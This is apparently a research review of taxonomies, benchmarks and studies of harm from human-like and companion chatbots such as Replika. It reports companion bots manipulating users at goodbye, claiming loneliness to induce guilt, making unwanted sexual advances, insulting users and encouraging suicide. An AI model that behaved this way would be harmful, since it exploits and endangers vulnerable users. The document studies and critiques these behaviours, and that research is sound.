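The benchmark could detect a companion chatbot that encourages suicide, because the encouragement would appear in the reply. It would probably miss one that writes "I'll be so lonely without you" every evening, because that sentence fits none of the 12 hazards. Version 1.0 also grades each reply to a single prompt, so it cannot measure effects that build up over weeks, as those of a warm chatbot did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A high AILuminate grade is therefore no evidence that a product's human-like behaviour is safe. Adding a thirteenth hazard would help only with human-like output that is objectionable on first reading, such as a claim to be a real person.

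### What reported incidents contain

Most of these lists come from the research literature and expert opinion. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) instead examines publicly reported harm. It combines two public, manually reviewed databases of AI incidents and keeps the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault.

They began with a list of harms drawn from Weidinger's 2023 taxonomy and one other, and revised it as they read. Two researchers trained together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. For each incident they recorded up to two harms (the most severe, if there were more), up to two groups of people harmed, and every contributing failure. If the report did not establish that anyone had been hurt, they assumed the worst. When a chatbot convinced a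 user to have her dog put down, for example, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong.

The resulting taxonomy has 41 harms in 12 categories. The largest category, "Autonomy", has 178 codings, of which 108 are for impersonation or identity theft and 69 are for the loss of intellectual property or similar rights. Only one is for the loss of autonomy or agency itself. The category therefore has little to do with dependence on AI, and its total isn't comparable with figures for the repository's subdomain on autonomy, which covers something different under the same name.

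Harms of the kind that human-like design might cause are mostly in the "psychological" category, which has 69 codings:

| Psychological harm | Codings |
|---|---|
| Sexualization | 46 |
| Harassment, abuse or intimidation | 12 |
| Emotional distress | 5 |
| Coercion or manipulation | 4 |
| Over-reliance | 1 |
| Addiction | 1 |

The largest group of psychological incidents involved pornographic images of people made without their knowledge. Over-reliance and addiction together accounted for two of the roughly 800 codings in the study.

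The 41 harms do not include emotional attachment, and Li and colleagues do not discuss companion chatbots as a group. Someone coding a case that involved one would have to record its consequences, such as emotional distress, manipulation or addiction. If the user died, "loss of life" (a physical harm, coded five times) would presumably take one of the two places, leaving one for everything that led to the death. The rule about severity is sensible for setting priorities, but it tends to leave the relationship out of the record in the most serious cases.

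The study also classifies what went wrong, using 14 "failure modes". Malicious use was by far the most common, with 198 codings. The group of design-related failures includes only problems with data collection, poor training data, and the resources AI consumes. A chatbot that works as its maker intended and holds users' attention by seeming to love them has no obvious place in this scheme. A coder might choose "failure of safety guardrails" or "unanticipated use", but either would make the case look like an accident.

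### What incident reports cannot show

Dependence on AI could be common even though it accounts for only two codings in 800, because both databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires that event to be sudden. Dependence usually can't be traced to a particular date. A user who talks to a companion for an hour longer each month, and sees friends a little less, may never do anything that a newspaper would report. Li and colleagues acknowledge that addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking are harms that accumulate and are unlikely to appear in their data.

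This affects one of their main conclusions. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes, and Li and colleagues infer that users benefit from generative AI at relatively little risk. They add that cumulative harms may fall largely on users and could change this balance. For AI companions, this caveat matters more than the finding, because the user is the person most likely to become attached.

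By contrast, an earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found that most harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes it easy to produce fake images and voices of other people. They may be right, but the earlier team used language models to classify its incidents, so the classification method could explain part of the difference.

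Incident databases also probably over-represent deepfakes, which make good news stories and are easy to understand, while companies have little incentive to report problems they find in their own products. The databases do not record how many people used a product without harm, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate. They also cannot establish causes. Li and colleagues describe their analysis as strictly correlational and recommend using it to decide where to investigate more rigorously. The reports of the five deaths suit this use, since each could prompt an inquiry into what the system wrote and how long the person had used it.

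The MIT AI Risk Repository added Li and colleagues' study in December 2025, along with eight other documents (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). The repository collects categories rather than incidents, so the study's counts do not carry over, and a harm coded once can have the same standing there as one coded 108 times. This is arguably an advantage for slow harms, which incident reports capture badly, but it means that a regulator cannot learn from either source how common emotional dependence is.

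### Relational harm and the chatbot format

A general taxonomy normally lists harms without specifying which products cause them. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, set nine types of harm against five classes of system. Their paper, published for a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, argues that the industry's concentration on chatbots is a choice with large social costs. Four of the nine rows read as follows, where "little" stands for "largely not applicable":

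| Type of harm | General AI | Language models | Chatbots | Language-model chatbots | Task-specific AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational and social harms | Little | Partial | Partial | Strong | Little |
| Reduced agency and autonomy | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Little |
| Loss of skills | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| New kinds of harm, such as deepfakes | Little | Strong | Little | Strong | Little |

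"General AI" here means all machine learning and automated decision systems. "Chatbots" are conversational interfaces built on any technology, including rule-based programs like ELIZA. "Language-model chatbots" are general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is an example of task-specific AI.

Ghosh and colleagues assigned the ratings in the table by their own judgement. They describe no procedure for assigning the ratings and report no check on whether other people would agree. They say they use the table to motivate their focus on language-model chatbots, which they rate as strongly associated with all nine types of harm. Because the rating is the same for every type, it cannot show which harms are characteristic of chatbots.

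The row for relational harms is more informative. Only language-model chatbots are strongly associated with these harms, while language models without a chat interface and chatbots without a language model are partially associated. This implies the plausible hypothesis that serious relational harm requires both fluent language and conversation. ELIZA could converse but not fluently, and a language model that summarises contracts gives its users little reason to feel cared for.

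Ghosh and colleagues are also more specific than the other general sources about the features responsible, naming anthropomorphic language, personalisation, memory, and emotional cues such as "I'm here for you". They describe how a user might start with homework and gradually move to a mental health problem in the same chat, because nothing in the interface marks the change. Some of their evidence is correlational. For example, they cite research in which people who used chatbots more intensively for companionship had lower wellbeing, but unhappy people may seek more companionship.

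The classes fit some products better than others. ChatGPT is clearly a language-model chatbot in the paper's sense. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, is less clearly general-purpose, and a talking toy has a physical body and talks with children. The paper mentions companion products in its text but does not give them a column in its table, so readers cannot tell from the table whether a product built for companionship carries more relational risk than an assistant that people use for it.

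As a remedy, they propose moving many tasks from chat to tools with sliders, visual controls or structured forms. Researchers could test the idea by having some people use a language model through a chat window and others use the same model through a form, then measuring attachment after a month. None of the experiments described earlier made this comparison.

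## Taxonomies that start from human-like features

The general taxonomies start with a harm, such as overreliance, and often omit the design feature behind it. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead start by listing features that can make a system seem human, then consider what could happen to the people who use it.

They build on *Mirages*, a 2023 paper by Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues, which they call the most comprehensive earlier overview of such features. As DeVrio and colleagues summarise it, Abercrombie's team reviewed research on dialogue systems and sorted human-like cues under voice, content, register and style, and roles. Hedging is one such cue, and so is posing as an expert. Akbulut and colleagues added features of social robots and voice assistants, which gave them a list of 19. The list has no headings, but its entries fall into three groups:

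| What the feature concerns | Features |
|---|---|
| The system itself | "I" and "my"; a personal history; internal states such as sadness; claims to be human; preferences and opinions; needs and desires; a need for physical activities such as eating; membership of a human group |
| The user | Feelings towards the user; a relationship ("You're my best friend"); similarity to the user; memory of what the user typed earlier; dependence on the user |
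| Outward presentation | A human-like avatar, face, voice, movement or name; looks that suggest a human identity group |

### Two mechanisms and eight harms

Akbulut and colleagues think these features do harm mainly through trust and emotional attachment. They worry about trust that comes from feeling close to a system, not trust that matches what it can do. People who feel close to a chatbot sometimes tell it things they would normally tell only a close friend, partner or relative, and a warm reply can lead them to share something even more intimate. Attachment gives the system, and so the company that makes it, influence over what the user believes and feels.

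From these mechanisms they derive five harms that researchers have already observed or can expect soon:

1. Loss of privacy: users hand personal information to a company or an unknown third party, and cannot always take it back. It may later leak or fall into the hands of a blackmailer.
2. Manipulation and coercion: users adopt the opinions of a beloved companion or leave their decisions to it. Akbulut and colleagues count this as a loss of autonomy even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone.
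3. Overreliance: users confide a mental health problem to a system that handles most such conversations acceptably and gets one badly wrong, perhaps during a crisis. The same can happen with medical, legal or financial advice.
4. Violated expectations: users come to expect a friend or partner, then feel betrayed when the system produces something cold or nonsensical.
5. False notions of responsibility: users feel guilty about neglecting the system's supposed needs, as described earlier.

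The general taxonomies also cover privacy, manipulation and overreliance, but they have no separate category for guilt towards a chatbot or for the feeling of betrayal when a companion stops behaving like a friend. The second gap matters for product safety because removing a human-like feature can hurt people who have already become attached. When the company behind Replika added safety measures that made its characters colder, users said they were "heartbroken" and compared the change to losing a loved one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest involving users in such changes.

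The paper adds three harms that might follow if human-like design became the norm. "Degradation" is a decline in human relationships as people come to prefer the easier company of AI. "Disorientation" is a social division in which people each have an assistant that agrees with them and no longer try to understand anyone else. "Dissatisfaction" is widespread unhappiness among people who have replaced human company with a machine that cannot return their affection.

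Disorientation has the weakest connection to human-like design. Its main cause is sycophancy, which a system with no name, voice or stated feelings could also show. Akbulut and colleagues do, however, expect flattery to be more convincing from a human-like assistant. Degradation and dissatisfaction are hard to reconcile, because people who find machines unsatisfying have a reason to go back to other people. The two could both happen only if people had lost the habit of human company or had nobody to go back to.

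Akbulut and colleagues concede that these three harms are hypothetical, and discuss them as a precaution. They also concede that some cues matter much less than others, but their list of features does not show which deserve more concern. For example, "I'm available to help" illustrates one entry and "You're my best friend" illustrates another.

### Following one sentence to a harm

The paper illustrates dependence on the user with the sentence "I feel lonely when you're not around". If a companion app displays this as a user is about to log off, many users would ignore it, but one who believes the app is lonely may feel needed and grow more attached to it. The user may then feel responsible for the app, and so feel guilty about an evening out and keep checking the app during it. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study of Replika users as evidence of this kind of guilt. The harm is whatever the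 user gives up, such as sleep or time with friends, to meet a need that does not exist.

The same sentence could lead to other harms on the list. A user who stays online to keep the app company will probably reveal more about their life, and a company could exploit the app's supposed loneliness to sell a subscription. If the app's next message is cold, the user may feel betrayed.

Akbulut and colleagues do not trace such paths or match particular features to particular harms. Their paper includes both the sentence and the guilt, but it does not estimate how much removing the sentence would reduce the guilt. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues cannot provide that estimate either, because they made a chatbot warmer in many ways at once.

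Some proposed remedies try to change how the user responds, not the human-like feature itself. One is a short artificial delay before a system displays its advice, which gives the user time to think independently. Another is a clear statement that the system is an AI. To support this second remedy, Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which people were less willing to endorse health messages labelled as AI-generated. That evidence concerns one-off persuasion and has little bearing on the user in the restaurant, who already knows that the app is a machine.

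### Types of human-like expression

DeVrio and colleagues also ended up with 19 categories, but their list covers only text, which excludes faces and voices, and divides it more finely. They collected 395 exchanges from news articles, research papers and social media. At least two researchers annotated each output, marking anything a reader might plausibly see as human. This broad criterion produced 3,954 annotations, about ten per exchange. The team then grouped the annotations and compared the result with eight earlier lists, including Abercrombie's.

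To help people notice such expressions, the paper offers five "lenses", which are broad impressions that a text can give. "Materiality", for example, is the impression of having a body or a place in the physical world.

| Lens | Types of expression it brings out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states | Intelligence; perspectives | "I find myself pondering questions" (Claude 3) |
| Social positioning | Identity; self-comparison; relationships | "Thank you, friend" (Google's LaMDA) |
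| Materiality | Embodiment; anticipation, recall and change | "I sit quietly for a while every day" (LaMDA) |
| Autonomy | Intention; right to privacy | "They are asking me to reveal information about myself" (Bing Chat) |
| Communication skills | Deliberate language manipulation; (dis)agreeableness | "Whatcha up to?" (Kindroid, a companion app) |

The other eight types are self-assessment, personality, reciprocation, pretence and authenticity, emotions, morality, conventionality, and vulnerability. They often overlap. When a user typed "She refused me today", Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce replied that someone had refused it too. DeVrio and colleagues classify this reply as reciprocation, though it also implies that the chatbot has feelings and a social life.

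The fine divisions help to distinguish between claims about having a body. When Kindroid suggested grabbing brunch, the user asked how that could work with an AI. Bing Chat once claimed to have watched a developer through a laptop's webcam. DeVrio and colleagues suggest that people might find claims like Bing Chat's more believable because they are less human, since software could conceivably use a webcam but could not eat brunch. A developer who removed only the most human-like claims might therefore leave the more misleading ones.

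DeVrio and colleagues deliberately leave harms out of their taxonomy. They argue that the harms of human-like AI have been hard to discuss partly because people lacked precise words for what these systems produce. With a shared vocabulary, researchers could vary one type of expression at a time and test, for instance, whether claims of embodiment make a system seem more human than moral judgements do. They also warn against simple rules about what a chatbot may write, because readers differ in what they find human-like and context changes the effect.

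Their method could not have supported conclusions about harm. They looked for exchanges that had already struck someone as human-like or harmful, and 15 of the 50 sources are about Bing Chat. The collection shows what language models have produced, but not how often they produce it or how it affects the people who read it.

The taxonomy also lacks a category for dependence on the user. A coder would probably mark "I feel lonely when you're not around" as an expression of emotion, vulnerability and relationship. Those labels fit, but none captures the pressure the statement puts on the user to come back.

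Everyday chatbot output is less extreme. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 replies from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. Half were a random sample, and the other half contained words such as "I" and "you". The study also examined replies from several GPT models to 100 prompts designed to draw out human-like behaviour. Direct questions about feelings often produced disclaimers, so some prompts used role-play or professional topics instead.

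Karami and colleagues identified 17 behaviours, many with very mild examples, such as "Glad you enjoyed it!" and "I apologize for the confusion". Some of the categories are too broad to be much use. They gave "I see" as an example of embodiment, and advice about which language to learn for a career as an example of reasoning. With categories this broad, almost any helpful answer is anthropomorphic, so a count of anthropomorphic answers would be a poor measure of risk.

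### Harm to people who never used the system

Akbulut and colleagues include a human-like voice among their 19 features and discuss its effect on the listener. But companies build synthetic voices from recordings of real people, and criminals can use these voices to deceive people who have never used the technology themselves. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) includes both the people recorded and the people deceived in its taxonomy of harms from speech generators, which are systems that turn text or speech into synthetic speech.

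The three researchers, all affiliated with Sony AI, collected 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023. They first tried to sort them using existing taxonomies, including Weidinger's, but found that these recorded what the harm was without recording who suffered it or who caused it. They therefore borrowed the idea of a "pathway to harm" from environmental risk assessment, where it means the chain of events that must happen before a harm occurs. A person can be exposed to a speech generator in four ways:

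- As its subject, when someone copies the person's voice or makes it speak words the person never spoke.
- By interacting with it, as when grandparents take a call from what sounds like a grandchild who has had an accident.
- By suffering because of it, with or without any contact.
- By exclusion from it, for example if a system does not work for people with speech impediments.

Swatting shows why this is useful. The user is a criminal who calls anonymously and uses a synthetic voice to report a bomb threat or similar emergency, and police storm a school or a private home. The speech generator deceives the police who interact with it, but they also do some of the harm. The people in the building may suffer injury, damage to their property and lasting distress without ever hearing the voice.

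In one example of harm to the subject, voice actors lost income because companies used their recordings to build synthetic voices that could replace them. This happened in several incidents. Some of the actors had signed contracts allowing unlimited use of their recordings, in one case as early as 2005, long before the current technology existed. Hutiri and colleagues call this use of recordings "identity hijack" rather than identity theft. Identity theft targets a particular person, but these companies wanted any voice of a certain type, such as female and North American.

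The four kinds of exposure overlap. "Suffers due to" describes an outcome, while the others describe a relation to the system, so one person often belongs in two categories. The actors are subjects who also suffer economic harm, and a grandparent who pays a fraudster both interacts with the system and suffers because of it. The overlap matters little if a coder can record both categories, but it would distort a count that allowed only one.

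The taxonomy also records who was responsible and why they acted. A company may create a system for profit, or someone may deploy an existing one to commit fraud or influence an election. Hutiri and colleagues do not treat AI systems as responsible, because they do not attribute intentions to the systems. Since the taxonomy still records the company's role, it avoids one problem that Maeda and Buening raised.

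The taxonomy has little detail on harm to users. Its category for people who interact with a speech generator contains only two broad types, "impacted by" and "deceived by", and no specific harms. A man who fell in love with a chatbot's voice and the audience of a television programme that recreated a dead person's voice would both be classed as "impacted by". The researchers also found no incidents of exclusion. Both gaps probably reflect the sources, because incident databases are poor at recording slow harms and the collection ends in 2023, when people had barely begun to use products such as ChatGPT's voice mode. Hutiri and colleagues suggest filling the gap on user harms from Weidinger's taxonomy, which includes becoming reliant on AI.

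### A benchmark for human-like behaviour

Once a taxonomy has named a feature, researchers can count how often it appears. The most thorough attempt is by Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, AnthroBench, draws on the lists by Abercrombie and Akbulut, and covers 14 behaviours that can appear in text:

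| Category | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claims to be a person | Sentience; personal history; personal relationships; first-person pronouns |
| Internal states | Desires; emotions; agency |
| Claims to have a body | Physical form; movement; sensory input |
| Relationship-building | Empathy; validation; relatability; explicit mention of a friendship or romance with the user |

"Validation" means affirming the user's opinions, feelings or experiences as legitimate. "Relatability" means claiming to share them.

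The test takes place in simulated conversations and has four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, 30 for each category, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?"
2. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro adapted each question to eight scenarios, two each for friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning. This gave 960 opening messages. In one life-coaching version, the childhood question comes from somebody with burnout.
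3. Gemini 1.5 Pro then played the user in a five-turn conversation with the model under test.
4. Three language models labelled each reply for 13 of the behaviours. A behaviour counted as present if at least two of them found it. The researchers used a simple word count for first-person pronouns.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, all from 2024. The four models showed similar patterns of human-like behaviour. Relationship-building was the most frequent category, followed by the use of first-person pronouns. Only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every model's replies. The researchers suggest that developers train their models in similar ways, discouraging references to a childhood or family but encouraging friendliness. Human-like behaviours were most common in conversations about friendship and life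 coaching, which lonely or anxious users are most likely to have.

Using AI to play the user and judge the replies makes the test easy to repeat, but could also bias it. Gemini played both the user and the chatbot in a quarter of the conversations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both a judge and a model under test. Ibrahim and colleagues checked for bias in several ways. The AI judges agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. For GPT-4o and Mistral Large, using a different model as the simulated user changed the exact frequencies of the four categories but not their ranking. The ranking also stayed the same when GPT-4o talked to a simulated user who wanted emotional support, or to one who was sceptical and challenging.

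The paper stresses that a test with only one question and answer would miss a lot. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn. This is a good reason to run longer tests, but it does not show that models become more human-like as a conversation goes on. Even if a rare behaviour were equally likely in every turn, about four-fifths of its first appearances would come after the first turn.

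Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a human-like reply was more likely when the previous reply had been human-like. They suggest that one such behaviour may set a pattern for the conversation. The topic could explain this just as well, because the simulated user had instructions to stick to the opening question. If that question was about childhood, for example, the later replies would probably be about childhood too.

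The researchers tested whether the 14 behaviours affect what people perceive by asking 1,101 adults to chat with Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. About half used a version instructed to show many of the behaviours, and the rest used a version instructed to show few. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the first group rated the chatbot 4 on average and the second rated it 3.25. Participants also described the chatbot in a short paragraph, and the researchers used a language model to estimate whether human pronouns such as "she" would fit the description better than "it". Human pronouns were about four times as likely to fit as "it" in the first group and about three times as likely in the second.

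This is good evidence that the 14 behaviours together make a chatbot seem more human, but it does not show which of them are responsible. The two versions were also deliberately made very different, so the result does not show that people would notice the small differences between the four commercial models.

### Newer models

*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to rerunning AnthroBench on newer models. It applied the definitions from AnthroBench and two other benchmarks to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It used different judges and conversations, so comparing its scores with AnthroBench's 2025 scores can't show whether chatbots have become more human-like.

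They added a comparison that Ibrahim and colleagues lacked, with human supporters from a 2021 collection of emotional-support conversations. All eight models showed more empathy and validation than the humans. Some models scored above the humans on relatability and others below. A benchmark on which chatbots can score as more "human-like" than people is partly measuring something other than human-likeness. Empathy and validation are probably better understood as signs of eagerness to build a relationship, which people show selectively. In one of the human conversations, for example, a supporter reassured someone who was anxious about a test, and then just asked what the score was.

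Kwok and colleagues also studied whether a chatbot's replies depend on what the user revealed earlier. A simulated user either shared only everyday facts or gradually revealed more, up to emotional vulnerability, before returning to everyday facts. For the four models in this experiment, 38 measures of behaviour differed between the two kinds of conversation right after the most personal disclosures. Four turns later, 30 of these differences were still detectable, but the typical difference had shrunk to 58% of its original size.

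In one of these conversations, the user mentioned panic attacks and then moved on to scheduling a school project. Several turns later, when the user needed to find the marking criteria, GPT-5.6 Sol gave advice on what to do if the search set off another attack. Some people would find this considerate and others intrusive, but Kwok and colleagues did not ask people for their reactions. A test that starts every conversation afresh will miss behaviour that depends on a shared history. AnthroBench does not measure memory of the user, although Akbulut and colleagues list it as a human-like feature.

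### From a score to a harm

A high AnthroBench score is evidence that people will see a model as human-like, which is only an early step toward harm. The next step, according to Akbulut and colleagues, is trust or attachment. In the experiments described earlier, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made a chatbot seem more human without increasing trust in it, while the warmer chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial did increase attachment. An AnthroBench score may therefore help predict emotional dependence, but it is a poor guide to whether people will believe a chatbot's mistakes.

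The behaviours also differ in how harmful they are. Ibrahim and colleagues describe first-person pronouns as relatively harmless, but cite evidence that claims about internal states can encourage overreliance and that validation can reinforce delusions in vulnerable people. A total score doesn't show these differences. A chatbot that writes "I don't have feelings" in every reply would score highly for pronouns, while one that writes "I feel lonely when you're not around" once a month would score very low. AnthroBench would probably label both that sentence and "I'm excited to help" as emotions.

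The scores are more useful for comparing versions of one model. A developer could run the benchmark before and after a change in training to see whether claims about emotions became more common. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) uses AnthroBench in roughly this way, to check whether training a model towards a value such as honesty or humour also changes its human-like language. Because Ibrahim and colleagues have published their AI judges, researchers could also apply them to records of real conversations and look for a link between human-like behaviour and users' wellbeing. Such a link would not prove that the behaviour caused harm, since unhappy users may steer conversations towards feelings.

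A high score for human-likeness can be a warning to one reader and a sign of progress to another. *AnthroDial* (2026) criticises AnthroBench and similar work for studying human-likeness without investigating how to develop models into human-like social agents. *HeartBench* (2025) likewise treats "anthropomorphic intelligence" as something to test models for. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could use the benchmark they created to increase human-like behaviour for manipulative ends. The maker of an AI companion could have an ordinary commercial reason to increase it, because empathy, validation and talk of friendship are much of what its customers pay for.

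## Taxonomies of harm from AI companions

AnthroBench and similar tests measure human-like behaviour in conversations that researchers staged. For AI companions, researchers also have conversations that users chose to share. Many of these are with Replika, an app in which each user creates an AI companion and talks to it as a friend, partner or confidant. The company Luka launched Replika in 2017, and the app had over 10 million users by 2023. Some users post screenshots of their chats on the Reddit forum r/replika, and researchers used data from the forum to build a detailed taxonomy of harmful companion behaviour.

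### Harmful behaviour in Replika chats

For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected posts from the forum dated March 2017 to March 2023. Software extracted the text from the screenshots in these posts and used its position on the screen to tell Replika's messages from the user's. This gave 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users, with each excerpt linked to the post it appeared in.

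The researchers first tried to sort the excerpts with categories from existing harm taxonomies, such as emotional harm, financial loss and loss of agency. Two of them independently coded 400 excerpts, but the scheme did not work because it concentrated on bad outcomes and had no suitable place for manipulation, sexual harassment or infidelity. They rebuilt it around what the chatbot did, borrowing categories from research on relationships between people. The new version had 12 harmful behaviours, and a second round of coding added one more.

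This is better evidence of a gap in general taxonomies than any comparison of their headings, because the researchers tried to use the categories on real conversations and had to give up. Some other general taxonomies might have failed less badly. Weidinger's 2023 taxonomy, for example, has an entry for persuasion and manipulation, but none for infidelity.

The two researchers coded 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts and found harmful behaviour in 454 of them, or 23%. GPT-4o then coded the other 33,390, using a definition and an example of each behaviour. Its agreement with the researchers on their 2,000 excerpts was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable. The final count was 10,371 harmful excerpts, or 29% of the collection, so GPT-4o probably flagged excerpts more readily than the researchers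 did.

The table gives each behaviour's share of the harmful instances.

| Category | Behaviour | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence (34.3%) | Sexual misconduct | 16.3% | Continuing sexual advances after a refusal |
| | Antisocial behaviour | 10.0% | Proposing a bank robbery for fun |
| | Physical aggression | 8.0% | Approving of hitting a brother with a belt |
| Relational transgression (25.9%) | Disregard | 13.2% | Changing the subject when a user's daughter has been bullied |
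| | Control | 6.2% | Telling a user to leave work early to spend time with it |
| | Manipulation | 3.5% | Asking for a necklace that the user would have to buy |
| | Infidelity | 3.0% | Confessing to a crush on someone else |
| Misinformation (18.7%) | Misinformation | 18.7% | Describing the French Open as a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate (9.4%) | Verbal abuse | 6.4% | Calling a user worthless |
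| | Biased opinion | 3.0% | Calling for the killing of minorities |
| Substance abuse and self-harm (7.4%) | Substance abuse | 4.5% | Offering cannabis on an imagined date |
| | Self-harm and suicide | 2.9% | Encouraging a user who plans to die |
| Privacy violations (4.1%) | Privacy violations | 4.1% | Claiming to have used a hidden camera |

Sexual misconduct often arose in role-play. Replika sold erotic role-play to adult subscribers, but people who saw the app only as a friend, and some minors, also reported unwanted advances. Relational transgressions depend even more on how the user sees the system, because Replika's output can amount to infidelity only if the user regards it as a partner. One user who did wrote, "My Replika cheated on me and she liked it".

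These shares are not rates of harm among users. Sexual misconduct makes up 16.3% of the harmful instances, but this does not show how many of Replika's millions of users experienced it. People post conversations they find shocking, funny or moving, and one person can post many times. The forum also had a popular game of giving Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do, which must have raised the count for antisocial behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also counted potential harm, so many instances involve behaviour that might hurt someone, with no report that it did.

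The data also predate current models. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) describes Replika as combining Luka's own version of GPT-3 with scripted dialogue. A current model would rarely mistake tennis for golf or respond to news of a bullied child by remarking that it is Monday. Misinformation and disregard together make up almost a third of the instances, and their shares are probably the most out of date. Control and manipulation do not depend on such mistakes, so there is less reason to expect them to have declined.

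### Who started it

Zhang and colleagues also classify the chatbot's role in a harmful exchange. They ask who started the harmful behaviour, and whether the chatbot took part directly or only encouraged or tolerated it. This gives four roles:

- **Perpetrator:** the chatbot starts the behaviour and carries it out. For example, Replika told a user, "You're a failure."
- **Instigator:** the chatbot starts it and encourages the user to join in. In one role-play, Replika arrived with beer and cocaine. The user's character overdosed and died, and Replika carried on with the story.
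- **Facilitator:** the user starts it and the chatbot helps. When a user mentioned wanting to drink excessively, Replika replied that it would be a pleasure to help.
- **Enabler:** the user starts it and the chatbot approves or fails to object. A user wrote about taking "a long dive off a tall building", and Replika answered, "LETS DO IT!!!"

The remedy may depend on the chatbot's role in the harm. A developer whose chatbot insults people without provocation should look at its training data, while one whose chatbot approves of suicide needs a way to recognise a user in danger. The enabler role also covers much of the harm from sycophancy, which is not one of the 13 behaviours.

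The paper gives no figures for how common each role was, and screenshots would be a poor source for them. Users choose where a screenshot begins, so an insult that looks unprovoked may follow provocation that the screenshot leaves out. The roles may also place too much blame on the software. Zhang and colleagues write that an AI system acting as a perpetrator bears the most responsibility, although they add that its developers are accountable for it. Hutiri's taxonomy of speech generators avoids this ambiguity by assigning responsibility only to people and companies.

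Zhang and colleagues propose "relational harm" as a new type of AI harm, meaning damage to a person's relationships with other people or to their ability to form them. This is narrower than harm from a felt relationship with an AI system, because it excludes a user who is hurt by Replika's insults but whose friendships are unaffected. They found hints of relational harm, such as users who hid an AI partner from their human partner, but screenshots of chats cannot show what happened to the human relationship.

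### Dependence and guilt

Laestadius and colleagues used the same forum to study why people stay with a companion that upsets them, which a list of harmful behaviours does not explain. They searched for posts containing terms related to mental health, loneliness and self-harm, and analysed 582 relevant posts by 500 usernames, written between June 2017 and April 2021. They developed their categories from the posts themselves, a method known as grounded theory.

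Negative or potentially harmful experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144; some posts described both. The ratio is weak evidence about Replika users in general, because the search terms included "panic attack" and "kill myself". But the posts do show how emotional dependence can develop. Lonely or distressed people found Replika comforting. It also produced statements about its own troubles and about missing them, which made them feel needed. Some then kept using it even when it made them feel worse.

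Laestadius and colleagues identify "role-taking" as the feature that separates dependence on the chatbot Replika from dependence on other technology. Role-taking means considering a partner's point of view when deciding what to do. Someone who gives up social media may miss it, but is unlikely to worry about how it feels. One Replika user felt guilty about not talking to the chatbot enough and imagined her sitting by her phone, waiting. Another told Replika of a plan to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt.

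Some users in crisis turned to Replika because they had nobody else, and its replies made things worse. One user asked whether it would be good if they killed themselves, and Replika replied that it would. Others exhausted themselves caring for a Replika that claimed to be depressed, or believed that their own depression had caused it. Users also posted waves of distressed messages after software updates and after Luka put many free features behind a subscription in late 2020.

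The study gives little support to the idea that Replika causes loneliness, since lonely users generally described themselves as lonely before they began using it. Several suicidal users reported that Replika had helped them significantly. The study also can't independently confirm Zhang's findings, because both studies used the same forum and their periods overlap by almost four years. It does fill a gap in Zhang's taxonomy, where Replika's claim to be lonely could be coded as control or manipulation but the user's guilt has no category. Akbulut and colleagues list that guilt among their harms as a false notion of responsibility.

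### What happens when a user says goodbye

To test whether a companion's apparent needs keep people from leaving, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* examines what happens when they try to go. In the audit described earlier, an average of 37.4% of replies to a goodbye were manipulative across five of the apps: 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its 200 replies was manipulative. Including it would lower the average to 31%.

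The most common tactic, found in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The next most common, at 21%, was to imply that the user's departure hurt the chatbot. These replies came after only four exchanges, so they do not require a long relationship. The researchers could not determine whether the companies intended this behaviour. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they picked popular characters at random, so some clingy replies may have come from characters written to be clingy.

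These tactics can work only on people who say goodbye. In three collections of real chatbot conversations, 11.5% to 23% of the conversations contained a farewell. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one, so the tactics would mostly reach the heaviest users.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes.

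| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| "Grabs you by the arm" | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
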